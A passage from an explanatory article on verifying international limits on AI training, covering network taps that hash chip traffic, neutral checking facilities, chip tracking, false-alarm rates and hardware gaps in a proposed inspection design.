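
Cankaya's cost and time figures are requirements for an acceptable system, not forecasts. The Oxford paper's estimate of a few years is more believable, but it depends on governments making a serious effort.

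Putting the check in a neutral place means guarding one building instead of a facility at every data center, but the host's secrets then have to travel, even if only in encrypted form. In one variant that Harack and colleagues propose, the equipment encrypts a newly trained model with keys from both sides, so the host cannot read its own model until the inspector has finished checking it and handed over a key. This gives the host a strong reason to cooperate. It also lets the inspector withhold the key to a very expensive model as leverage in an unrelated dispute, which a government would be unlikely to accept.

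Baker and colleagues treat taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside features built into chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programs the closest to ready. They add that taps are of little use if the chips encrypt what they send each other, unless the host supplies the keys for use in a secured facility. Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but they would require changes to some of the industry's most advanced hardware.

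### Hidden data centers and false alarms

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that taps cannot reveal a data center the inspector does not know about, so the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of the design, replying that the solutions were more political than technical. The objection is sound and applies to any monitoring system that starts from declared sites. Baker and colleagues partly answer it by proposing that inspectors track chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the location and ownership of a random sample. Chips sold before an agreement would be harder to trace.

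False alarms worry Cankaya more. An inspector can't tell from a failed match whether the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the software made a mistake. If one honest recomputation in a million failed, 11,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three months. If one in 10,000 failed, there would be about one a day, and a host could pass off a failure caused by cheating as one more fault. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal failure rate first, then agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The paper leaves the design of those steps to others.

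Much of the hardware is also missing. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic with fixed circuits at full speed, though researchers have largely solved the design problem. It is still unclear how to power the taps and the facility without giving either side a way to interfere, or where the inspector's end of the fiber should be. A host that controls the cable beyond the splitter could drop hashes before they reach the inspector. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign a running summary of everything they have sent, so that the inspector could later detect a missing hash.

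The results so far cover separate pieces of the design, such as the emulator and the early wiping experiments, and Cankaya's emulator results are self-reported. Together, the results make the design more plausible but provide little evidence of how it would withstand a state trying to defeat it. Testing that would require a working pod with taps and a checking facility, and a team of attackers with time to look for a way around them.
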